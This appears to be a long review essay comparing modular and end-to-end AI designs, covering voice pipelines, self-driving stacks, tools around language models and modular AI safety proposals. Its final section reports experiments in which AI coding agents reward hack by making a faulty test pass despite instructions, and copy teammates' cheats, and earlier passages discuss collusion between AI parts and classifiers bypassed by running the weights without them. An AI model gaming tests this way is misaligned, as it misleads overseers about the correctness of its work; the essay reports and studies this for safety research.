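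The hardware explanation also leaves much unexplained. FiLM and the neural module networks were both small enough to train on ordinary hardware, and FiLM still performed better. Mittal and colleagues found poor routing in small networks that each took a few hours to train on one processor. Faster hardware would have let them train more of these networks, but it would not have improved the routing.

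### What benchmarks measured

Researchers mostly compared architectures by their accuracy on test questions that resembled the training questions. This didn't measure whether a developer could remove one part of a network without damaging the rest, and it usually didn't measure whether the network could handle new combinations of familiar elements. A modular design could therefore do what its designers wanted and still score lower than a jointly trained network.

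Modular networks often look better when researchers measure more than performance on familiar data. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), modular and ordinary networks learned functions composed of simpler functions. Both did about equally well on data like the training data, but the ordinary networks did much worse on unfamiliar data. The modular networks had learned the component functions correctly, apart from their scale. Tests on SQOOP gave a similar result when the modules were arranged correctly.

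Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson* relays a reply to Sutton that makes the same point about AI research in general. In speech recognition, a better test score is more or less what people want, but when the goal is vaguer, a method can score better without bringing anyone closer to it.

Benchmarks don't fully explain these wins either. CLEVR includes a test of new combinations, and the module networks of 2017 did no better on it than FiLM. Developers of large models have also found that adding data can make many unfamiliar cases familiar, so generalising well from little data has less practical value. But more data is no substitute for separability, because it doesn't make a capability easier to remove and could make removal harder if more of the network learns it.

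### Structure that forms by itself

Perhaps monolithic networks don't need designed modules because training produces something similar. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to the rest. They measured this with the normalised cut, or n-cut, which for groups $X_1$ to $X_k$ is

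$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave group $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all connections at its neurons, counting internal ones twice because both ends are in the group. For example, suppose there are two groups, each a pair of neurons joined by a connection of strength 3, and a single connection of strength 1 links the groups. Each group has a volume of 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7. Dividing by the number of groups gives 1/7, roughly the fraction of connection strength that leaves a group.

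Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer, because any uneven set of weights will form some clusters. Large image classifiers trained on ImageNet were more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Small networks trained on digits were also usually more clusterable than their copies, especially if they were trained with dropout, which turns off random neurons during training.

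The effect was modest, however. In pruned digit-recognition networks trained with dropout and divided into ten groups, about 67% of the connection strength still ran between groups, compared with 74% in the shuffled copies. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), calls such networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Half of its networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs were less clusterable than all of their shuffled copies.

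Filan and colleagues also encouraged clusters by starting training with weaker connections between groups of neurons. This did not reduce accuracy in simple networks, but it had much less effect on clustering in convolutional ones. They tried a second method, a penalty during training, only on a very small network because it seemed too slow for larger ones. Just before publication, they discovered that a coding problem caused most of the slowness.

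The study did not show that the clusters had distinct functions, because it examined only weights, and it covered only image classifiers. Csordás and colleagues object that a neuron can carry signals for several functions, so groups of neurons may not correspond to functions. They did find specialisation when they searched for the weights each function needs. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they removed the weights needed only to recognise aeroplanes. Accuracy on aeroplanes dropped sharply while accuracy on the other classes changed little, and the network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

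The researchers did not find reuse. On SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must turn into actions, they first trained a network on every kind of combination. They then kept only the weights needed for a subset that contained all the words and rules but left out some combinations. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell. The network had therefore learned some combinations separately instead of applying general rules, and this kind of structure helps only with familiar commands.

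Much larger models seem more orderly. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four areas. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most. Two tasks in the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different areas. They then ablated the neurons for one task, usually by replacing their activity with that from a version of the problem with a different answer, and tested the model on the other tasks.

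| Area of the ablated task | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same area | Accuracy lost on tasks in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code) | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Han and colleagues suggest that interference causes such separation. A passage may require several kinds of reasoning at once, and a training step that improves one could damage another if both used the same neurons. Training does not reward using few neurons, so saving energy, a common explanation for modularity in the brain, cannot be the reason for the separation here.

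In these models, arithmetic problems in words and in symbols used many of the same neurons, which looks like the reuse that Csordás and colleagues did not find. The two results don't directly conflict, since shared neurons can have separate weights. But they make it more plausible that designed modules lost partly because large networks already avoid the worst interference. Neither result shows that a developer could remove a skill from such a network. The models scored above 80% on average in each area before the ablations, so a loss of 8 or 32 points left much of the ability intact. The areas are also very broad, and dangerous knowledge would be a small part of one of them.

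### Predictions of a revival

In 2019, Amer and Maul tentatively predicted that as problems grew harder, extra depth and better training tricks would stop being enough, and progress would then require modularity. They compared this to software, where faster hardware had long hidden inefficient programs. By late 2026, those methods had not reached the predicted limit. Modular layers did spread through large language models, and Amer and Maul had expected modularity to complement deep learning rather than replace it. But developers adopted mixture-of-experts layers to get more from their computation while scaling was still working well.

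In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Salatiello (2026) argues that AI needs modules suited to particular problems. He notes that brains are modular at many scales and learn with far less data and energy than AI systems do. By the estimates he cites, training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 400 times what a human brain uses in 18 years. He also relies on the No Free Lunch Theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every possible problem.

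This last step is weak because the theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. The problems people care about share a lot of structure, and large monolithic networks have learned a very wide range of them. Salatiello also counts the layers of an ordinary deep network as modules, so the success of monolithic networks can't be evidence against modularity in that sense.

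He acknowledges that modular networks generalise strongly only when designers know the structure of the task and use it to assign the modules. When nobody knows the structure, the modules often fail to specialise and bring no consistent gain. He answers Sutton that scaling is expensive, harms the environment and is running out of public text. Those are good reasons to use data and energy more efficiently, but better data would help a monolithic network too.

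### If accuracy is not the goal

A designer who values separable parts more than accuracy can set some of these explanations aside. The benchmark explanation depends entirely on what people choose to score. Blocking transfer still lowers accuracy, but a boundary meant to keep some knowledge out of the rest of the network is supposed to block transfer. The bitter lesson also loses some force, because a boundary drawn to make material removable isn't meant to help the network solve problems. But Sutton's warning that human categories are too simple still applies to whoever decides which material belongs behind the boundary.

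Structure that forms by itself becomes a reason to use designed modules, because a network may learn the same skill twice. A second copy of addition doesn't reduce accuracy, but it would still work after the first was deleted.

Modules and routers are hard to train together, whatever the designer's goal. The difficulty disappears only if labels replace the learned router, as they did in DEMix, and then someone has to supply correct labels. A network that needs unusual hardware operations, or training methods that few engineers have used, also costs more to build, whatever it is for.

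## Pipelines of separate models

Every design described so far divides up a single network. A pipeline connects separate models, which pass each other something a person can read, such as a sentence or a list of objects. The visual programs of 2023 were pipelines of this kind, and a developer could in principle replace their separately trained parts one at a time. But single models have taken over much of the work of pipelines in speech and driving. Some of the old boundaries between parts remain in those fields, and developers have added a few new ones.

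### Three models in a phone call

A voice assistant built as a pipeline uses three main models. A recogniser turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. A small additional model, the turn detector, predicts when the caller has finished speaking. ChatGPT's first voice mode chained three models this way, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes that earlier mode's responses as slow and stilted.

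A transcript also leaves out tone and timing. "That's just great" reads the same whether the caller is pleased or furious. A speech-to-speech model receives the tone and timing because it takes in audio directly, though it may not use them. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two such models with pipelines built on the same language models. One of them, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its matching pipeline. The models kept information about how people spoke but failed to act on it, which the paper attributes to their training objectives.

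The other expected gain from a single speech model is speed, but *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) measured about 702 milliseconds to the first sound from a single model and about 755 from a pipeline with overlapping stages. If the stages ran one after another, with 0.3 seconds for the recogniser, 0.5 for the language model and 0.2 for the synthesiser, the caller would wait a full second. LiveKit, whose software connects such models, explains that modern pipelines overlap the stages. The language model starts on a partial transcript while the caller is still talking, and the synthesiser starts on the first words of the reply.

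*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compared two pipelines with GPT-Live, the speech model OpenAI released in July 2026. Each system negotiated freight prices in 77 simulated calls and heard the same recordings of one speaker.

| | Pipecat pipeline | LiveKit pipeline | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
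| Median wait for an answer | 2.6 seconds | 3.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Error rate on all words | 6.0% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Error rate on amounts of money | 13.0% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| Calls in which a stray "ok" became a deal | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | none |

Callers waited less with GPT-Live than with the faster pipeline, but that difference could be due to chance. The systems differed more in how accurately they recognised what callers said. When a pipeline's speech recogniser gets an amount wrong, the language model can't correct it from the audio, because the model receives only text. But both pipelines used the same recogniser, so the result may reflect that product more than pipelines in general. The last row counts calls in which the caller said "ok" while the agent was talking, just to show attention, and the system recorded it as agreement.

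Larger comparisons also favour speech-to-speech models for conversation, but less clearly for accuracy on the task. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on simulated customer and staff calls. On a turn-taking scale from 0 to 1, pipelines scored 0.28 to 0.58 and speech-to-speech models 0.82 to 0.83. The most accurate pipeline passed 50% of calls on accuracy and the best speech-to-speech model 47%, a difference within the margin of error. But that pipeline was so slow that under 1% of its calls counted as a good experience for the caller, compared with 57% for the speech-to-speech model.

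Bogavelli and colleagues found that when callers had a French accent and spoke over café noise, pipelines completed 19 percentage points fewer tasks on average, while speech-to-speech models completed no more than 5 points fewer. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* found that pipelines did better than speech-to-speech models in noise. It matched the language models across the two designs, which better isolates the effect of the design, but Bogavelli and colleagues tested more systems and complete conversations.

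In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 systems difficult calls about electricity bills. The top four, all speech-to-speech models, completed 38% to 45% of the calls, while the best pipeline completed 36%. The test did not isolate the effect of design, because six of the eight pipelines used the same small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, while GPT-Live used a newer one for tool use. Pipelines were the cheapest systems. Three cost 5 to 11 cents per call, compared with about 20 cents for the leaders.

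Pipelines have kept their lead in speech translation, where most of the information that matters is in the words. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) reports that they did better than direct speech translation in most of the recent evaluation campaigns.

### Why some products keep the transcript

OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's voice pipeline in two steps. Advanced Voice Mode put listening, reasoning and speaking into one model but kept the turn detector. GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time, so it no longer needs a detector to start its replies. But it introduced a new boundary between models, because the speech model passes harder questions to a separate text model.

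*How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, by OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026), describes this as decoupling talking from deeper thinking. The conversation continues while a slow search runs. OpenAI can also upgrade the thinking model without retraining the talking one. The thinking model was GPT-5.5 at launch. By September, developers could connect GPT-6 Astra or another company's model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). One customer reported that replacing its pipeline with GPT-Live let it delete 23,000 lines of code.

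Businesses that take customer calls have more reason to keep the full pipeline. Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, writes that models that combine the steps usually lack the reliability, capability and observability that business use demands. ElevenLabs argues that a single network makes it hard to enforce compliance rules, debug a failed response or switch to a better language model. ElevenLabs sells pipelines, so it has an interest in this argument, but OpenAI sells both designs, and its developer guide, *Voice agents*, recommends a pipeline for similar reasons. With a pipeline, a company can store the transcript, run policy checks before the language model replies, and generate speech only once an answer is approved.

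In a pipeline, the language model receives the caller's speech only as a transcript, so an auditor can read exactly what it acted on. GPT-Live supplies transcripts too, but it responds to the audio, and a transcript could differ from how the model interpreted that audio. Bogavelli and colleagues found that the share of conversations with policy violations was about 25 percentage points higher for speech-to-speech models than for the other systems. They caution that a system that finishes more calls also has more chances to break a rule.

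OpenAI had to rebuild some of the structure it had removed. ChatGPT's display and parts of its safety infrastructure still work on separate messages, so a server divides the continuous conversation into turns and keeps revising the newest one until it is clear who is speaking. The user may already have heard an answer by the time its text is final, so OpenAI added safeguards that can redirect the model or end the conversation while the model is speaking.

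### Perception, prediction and planning

A traditional self-driving system is also a pipeline. Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into a list of objects with their positions and speeds, prediction estimates where those objects will move, and planning chooses a path for the car. Engineers can test each stage separately, for example by checking whether perception found every cyclist.

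Errors pass forward because each stage receives only the previous stage's output. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an object on the road is an empty bag and a 20% chance that it is a rock. If braking carries a penalty of 1 and hitting a rock carries a penalty of 100, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the car should brake. But if the perception model outputs only its best guess, "bag", the planner won't brake. Engineers can add probabilities to the output, but they can't anticipate everything a planner might need.

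End-to-end training deals with this by sending the planning error back into perception, which can then learn the distinctions that matter for driving. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) names this joint optimisation as the advantage over modular pipelines.

The best-developed argument for separate parts comes from Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to car makers. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) describes the choice between separate parts and a single network as a trade-off between bias and variance. A fixed list of objects introduces bias because it can't describe everything on a road. A single network avoids this bias but has higher variance, so it needs far more data to handle unfamiliar situations reliably.

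Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz illustrate the problem with 1,000 rare situations, each of which causes one failure per billion hours of driving. Together they cause one failure per million hours. To reach one failure per ten million hours, the developer must fix 900 of the situations. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would have about one failure per day, so Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that fixing the 900 would take around three years.

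Their estimate is too low even on their own assumptions, because failures become rarer as the developer fixes them. With $k$ situations left, the fleet waits an average of $1{,}000/k$ days for the next failure, and the total is

$$\sum_{k=101}^{1{,}000} \frac{1{,}000}{k} \approx 2{,}300 \text{ days}$$

or more than six years. However, the same sum applies to a pipeline that improves only by learning from its failures. It shows that collecting data can be a slow route to safety, but not that separate stages are a faster one.

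Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also dispute the idea that end-to-end training removes hand-written rules. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so Tesla had to remove those examples from its training data. This moved the rule from the driving software to the selection of data, where they think mistakes may be harder to find. Mobileye has since argued that a pure end-to-end approach "awakens the alignment problem", the difficulty of making an AI system's goals match human ones.

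### What Tesla, Waymo and Mobileye build

These companies are the closest precedent for modular AI safety designs, because some of them argue that extra parts make their systems safer, and they do so in a competitive market. Most public information about their systems comes from the companies themselves.

Tesla makes the strongest case against separate stages. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, presented the company's end-to-end model at a workshop in October 2025 (*A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, 2025). In a post quoted in *Introduction: A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, he called the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined" and argued that human values are easier to learn from data than to write down. Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* gives the example of deciding whether to drive around a puddle.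 In Tesla's network, gradients flow from the controls back to the sensor inputs.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has moved a long way in the same direction. It once used many specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this "modular spaghetti" and reports that it became impossible to maintain at scale. The company now uses a few large models. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the components of its main model exchange learned vectors and training sends gradients through all of them.

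But Waymo kept two things that a pure end-to-end network lacks. Its model also outputs objects and road features in a form people can read, and a separate layer in the car checks every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer blocks any path that risks a collision.

The readable objects are a weaker safeguard than the path check. The learned vectors can carry information that the list of objects omits, so the list may not show why the model chose a path. The path check doesn't need that explanation, because every driving decision has to pass through it as a path. But the check may not be fully independent of the main model, which also supplies signals for it, according to Waymo's 2025 account. If the model misses an obstacle, the check might miss it too.

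Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Thirumalai gave no figures, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo is promoting would favour Waymo.

Mobileye keeps more of the traditional pipeline. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes combining end-to-end learning with purpose-built parts, with engineers developing perception, planning and actuation separately. Several sensors and methods overlap, so that one can compensate if another fails. A fixed set of rules, called RSS, contains basic safety principles, so the system doesn't have to learn them. GM also uses an approach between modular pipelines and pure end-to-end learning, which GM's *Compound AI* (2026) presents as a balance between large-scale learning, safety and interpretability.

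Mobileye and Waymo also divide work by speed, much as GPT-Live does. *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) reports that Mobileye is developing a slower reasoning layer above the one that makes immediate driving decisions. Waymo uses a vision-language model for this slower reasoning. The model is too slow to control the car, but it can recognise that a burning vehicle ahead is a reason to turn around even when the lane is clear.

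The word "modular" has become less informative in the self-driving industry. Yoshida notes in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that some companies use "modular end-to-end" for systems made of smaller networks that train together. Such a system may be modular only in the weakest sense of having separate blocks.

### Why safety records can't settle the argument

Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars prevented crash injuries to at least 841 people in 270 million driverless miles through the end of June 2026. The estimate compares Waymo's whole system with human drivers, so it can't show how much the separate path check contributed.

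Comparing Waymo with Tesla wouldn't show this either, because Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo adds lidar (which measures distance with lasers), radar and detailed maps. A fair test would change only the architecture and keep the sensors, maps, roads and amount of human supervision the same. Waymo says it has tried both approaches, so it is well placed to run such a test, but neither its blog posts nor the Axios interview gives results from one.

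The available numbers often measure different things. In 2024, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz compared a target for their own company, Mobileye, with the reported performance of its rival Tesla. The target was 10 million hours between failures, and the Tesla figure was roughly 10 hours. The Tesla figure came from a public tracker of critical interventions by drivers supervising an older version of the software, so it counted interventions rather than crashes.

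### Tools around a language model

Even the most capable chatbots use other software for some tasks. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give the example of asking ChatGPT to multiply 3,456 by 3,678. The language model writes a short program, which runs and returns 12,711,168, and the model then puts the result into a sentence. A network could learn long multiplication from examples, but ordinary code is exact and needs no training data.

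Search and retrieval stay outside the model because information is easier to change or remove there. Retrieval software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's input. A company that changes its refund policy can edit one document instead of retraining the model. It can also limit a document to certain employees or delete it. If the model never trained on that document or a copy of it, deletion removes the information once the text is no longer in the model's current input. That is cleaner removal than most of the removable experts achieved, but it doesn't affect anything the model learned in pretraining.

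External software can also withhold information from the model. The highest price the freight agents could accept was 21,000 pesos, and only a price-checking function had this number. The agent sent the function an amount and got back "accepted" or "rejected". So the agent could not tell a caller the limit outright, although a persistent caller might work it out by seeing which offers failed.

Rules about access work similarly. In the calls about electricity bills, software blocked the account tools until the caller had proved their identity. The systems followed this restriction in 99.0% of calls but made the required account changes correctly in only 54.8%. The first figure is high partly because a call could pass even if the agent never reached the account. The software could also stop a model only from looking up account details, not from inventing them.

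Safety classifiers are separate models that read a user's request or the main model's output and flag dangerous content. The main model can also learn to refuse dangerous requests, but changing what it refuses means training it again and checking for side effects. A developer can update a classifier after a new kind of attack, test it alone, and use it with several models. A classifier requires extra computation, and it can miss harm that isn't visible in the text it reads. The dangerous knowledge also stays in the main model, so someone with a copy of the weights could access it by running the model without the classifier.

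### What the surviving interfaces have in common

| Boundary | What crosses it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn detector to speech model | A signal that the caller has finished | GPT-Live no longer needs it to start replying |
| Recogniser to language model | Words, without tone | Gone from ChatGPT's main voice mode, kept in many business products |
| Perception to planning | A list of objects | Waymo added learned vectors, and Tesla trains across it |
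| Planner to safety check | A proposed path | Waymo kept it |
| Speech model to text model | A request with its context | GPT-Live introduced it |
| Language model to calculator | A short program | ChatGPT uses it |

The boundaries between components that lasted are mostly those where the message contains what the receiver needs. A model can write out a multiplication as a program without losing anything, and a proposed path shows a checker where the car will go. But a transcript loses the caller's tone, and a list of objects may lose the uncertainty about whether something is a bag or a rock. Where that loss mattered, developers usually moved to joint training. Business pipelines are an exception because their owners value a readable transcript enough to accept the loss.

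Timing also matters, because callers notice a delay of even a fraction of a second in a reply but will wait longer for a search result if the conversation continues. The separate part also often belongs to someone other than the model's developer or has to change on its own schedule, as documents, prices and safety policies do.

Most of these boundaries are where a system fetches something or is about to act, and few are in the middle of its reasoning. This favours safety measures that check requests and actions. Dangerous knowledge is harder to separate this way if a model has to combine it with ordinary chemistry or biology at every step of an answer.

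## Proposals for safer AI built from separate parts

Companies keep some parts of their pipelines separate because people can check what passes between them. Several AI safety proposals would extend this practice to much more capable systems. Some call for building a system from components with limited jobs, so that no component has both its own goals and the means to pursue them. Others keep a single network but train it so that people can trace how it works. Researchers have built and measured small traceable networks, though these required a lot of compute. Support for using limited components still comes mostly from argument.

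### Services and open agencies

Researchers studying superintelligence have typically imagined a single AI system that has goals, makes plans and acts on them. Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology pioneer then at the University of Oxford, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could instead take the form of many services. As Sotala (2020) defines it, a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would count, even though good translation requires detailed knowledge of engineering, history and science, because the bounds apply to the task and not to what the service knows.

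Drexler's slides on *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) argue that AI research and development is a collection of tasks, and that AI could increasingly automate those tasks to develop new AI services. When someone needed a new ability, the existing services would develop another service to provide it. Drexler calls these services comprehensive because together they could do anything people might want from a general AI, and the idea is known as Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

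The parts of such a system exchange task descriptions and results. For a drug company, one service might search the literature, another might propose molecules, and people would decide which to make. The separation is meant to avoid a single agent that improves itself in pursuit of lasting goals. CAIS can still include agents, but *Comprehensive AI services* quotes Drexler describing them as "a class of service-providing products" that progress does not depend on.

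Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, later applied this to important decisions. In the usual picture of a dangerous AI, as Drexler describes it, the goals and plans are inside one system, which may keep them secret and act to overcome opposition. An open agency gives these functions to different parts:

1. People set a goal.
2. Some models propose several plans, and others criticise them.
3. People choose a plan.
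4. Other models carry out limited steps while people monitor the results.

The parts exchange plans and criticisms in a form that people can read. A planning model receives its goal as a prompt, so it should have no reason to resist changes to that goal. Drexler also argues that language models can readily play these roles.

Looking back in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that the abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were nothing like the technology he had anticipated. Developers do build systems from models with different roles, which makes the description plausible but does not show that the arrangement would keep a very capable system safe.

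### Cognitive emulation and Scientist AI

The AI safety company Conjecture focused more on how each part reasons. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) aims for "predictably boundable systems", which Conjecture considers a simpler goal than a fully aligned general AI. Such a system would solve problems by steps resembling human reasoning, so that its abilities and failures also resemble human ones. Its parts would pass each other intermediate reasoning that a person could follow. *Cognitive Emulation* rejects what it calls "Magical" end-to-end systems, whose abilities nobody understands well enough to limit.

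The proposal is hard to assess because Conjecture withheld most of the technical details, believing that other developers were racing to build powerful AI. One commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* objected that the work was so disconnected from other safety research that it would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another thought a really different approach was worth trying because researchers mostly don't know how to align AI.

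Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to separate understanding from acting. His proposed Scientist AI would predict what is true or what would happen, without preferring any outcome. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build it, argues that even very deep understanding can exist without preferences about how the world unfolds. The design is meant to reduce the risk that a system trained to imitate people and achieve results will acquire goals its developers never specified.

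The central part is a Predictor, which Bengio describes as learning from statements that include their context. For example, "the drug is safe" might become "the manufacturer says the drug is safe", and the Predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true. It approximates a Bayesian posterior, meaning it weights every explanation by how well it fits the evidence and how plausible it was beforehand.

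Suppose the evidence gives a 90% chance to a theory under which a planned experiment has a 1% risk of causing harm, and a 10% chance to a theory under which the risk is 60%. The Predictor should report

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.069$$

or about 7%. A system that used only the likelier theory would report 1%. Other software could use the Predictor as a guardrail by blocking any action whose estimated risk exceeded, say, 5%. Questions and probabilities would cross this boundary, and the Predictor itself would take no action.

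In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a formal safety argument for such a Predictor. The argument makes the proposal much more precise, but a trained network would only approximate the posterior, and someone would have to show that its errors did not favour particular outcomes. Critics also worry that frontier AI is advancing too quickly and too expensively for Scientist AI to arrive in time. LawZero had about 30 employees in February 2026 and planned to grow to more than 100.

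| Proposal | Parts | What passes between them | Danger it addresses | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS | Services with bounded tasks | Task descriptions and results | One self-improving agent with lasting goals | Many services exist, but the safety claim is an argument |
| Open agency | Planners, critics, human decision-makers and models that carry out steps | Goals, plans and assessments | Secret plans, and goals that a system defends | Models can play the roles, but the safety claim is an argument |
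| Cognitive emulation | Human-like reasoning steps | Readable intermediate reasoning | Abilities that nobody can bound | An outline, with most details withheld |
| Scientist AI | A Predictor, and the people or software that use it | Questions and probabilities | Goals acquired unintentionally in training | A formal argument for an idealised Predictor |

### Whether the boundaries would last

End-to-end training could blur all of these boundaries, as it did in the module network whose red-object finder also responded to the word "right". If a developer trained a planner and its critic together and rewarded both whenever a project succeeded, the critic could learn to approve risky plans that usually work. The two models would still exchange readable text, but the criticism would no longer be independent.

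Open agencies don't require this kind of training. A developer can train the models separately, or freeze one language model and give it different instructions for each role. Models trained separately lose whatever they could have gained from learning together. Using one frozen model avoids that problem, but the planner and the critic then have the same weights, so they aren't separate modules by the definition used here and probably have the same blind spots.

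Another objection is that difficult work cannot be divided so finely. Either the parts are too limited to do it, or one part becomes capable enough to pose the whole alignment problem by itself. Defenders of the open agency model reply that it never required unintelligent parts, and that it relies instead on collusion being hard for capable systems when their roles differ and people can compare their answers. That reply is reasonable, but safety then depends on how the parts influence each other, which tests of single models cannot measure.

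### Why agents may out-compete tools

In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that systems that only advise people will lose to systems that act, partly because acting without waiting for approval saves time. If a project takes 200 steps and a person needs three minutes to approve each one, approval alone takes ten hours. Gwern also argued that agents will become more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own experiments, data and computations learns more than one that waits for people to supply them.

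This objection applies especially to Scientist AI. Someone could ask the Predictor which action would most probably make money, carry out the answer automatically, and repeat. The combined system would behave like an agent even though the Predictor itself had no goals. According to Fortune (2026), Bengio said at Davos in 2025 that companies were investing heavily in agents because they could make "the fast buck" there, and called the pressure to automate work "irresistible". He also thinks a safe method could be misused for political reasons, so LawZero has recruited a board to oversee how its work is used.

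CAIS is less exposed, because it allows a service to act if its task has limits. A coding agent that fixes one bug and stops is a service. Open-ended jobs, such as earning as much money as possible with little supervision, are a harder case. A collection of services could do the productive work, but a buyer might still prefer an agent that needs no one to manage it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* similarly treats CAIS as a reason to think that advanced AI need not be agentic, although pressures may push it toward agency.

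The market has since moved toward agents, as Gwern predicted. By November 2026, agents that use tools and act with little human direction had become common in software, science and finance. Many of them work on bounded tasks, so their spread doesn't refute Drexler, but it does count against designs in which people must approve every step. It doesn't show how much developers would give up to keep such limits.

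### When safe parts form an unsafe whole

A system can also go wrong even if each of its parts is safe. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* compares this to harmful corporations made up of good people, and to the tragedy of the commons, in which people's individually reasonable choices ruin a shared resource. The commenter also disputes the claim that an open agency's goals would be easy to change, because corporations and totalitarian regimes have many components too, and their goals can be very hard to change.

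Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the CAIS report raises a related worry that services will naturally be better at measurable goals, such as getting more clicks, than at vague ones, such as giving readers something of real value. Every service could do exactly what its buyer asked and still leave society as a whole worse off. The review suggests that safety researchers should work on making AI equally good at vague goals.

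The best experimental evidence on this objection comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. Vaid instructed the agents not to special-case the test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

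Agents in teams could open a file that contained their teammates' code, usually with a label of "accepted" or "rejected". These results, from several of the experiments, are for a model called gpt-5.6-luna:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team with an empty file, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
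| After seeing an accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged the cheat in the file | 34% |

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of seeing the cheat, because the team instructions also explained how acceptance worked. That explanation alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. The effect was still very large in a cleaner experiment, where Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file. With one accepted cheat in the file instead of none, gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%. The rate for gpt-4.1 went from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra started at 17% and reached 58%.

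Vaid gives two explanations. Agents may treat the label as permission, since they often cited it when explaining their decisions. The teammate's code also gives them a working method, which would explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file cheated too.

Cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating persisted in one setting but not in another. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. In the 256-agent networks, all 3,055 agents followed the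 rule on their second problem.

Warnings helped most when they came early. In one experiment with unlabelled code, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

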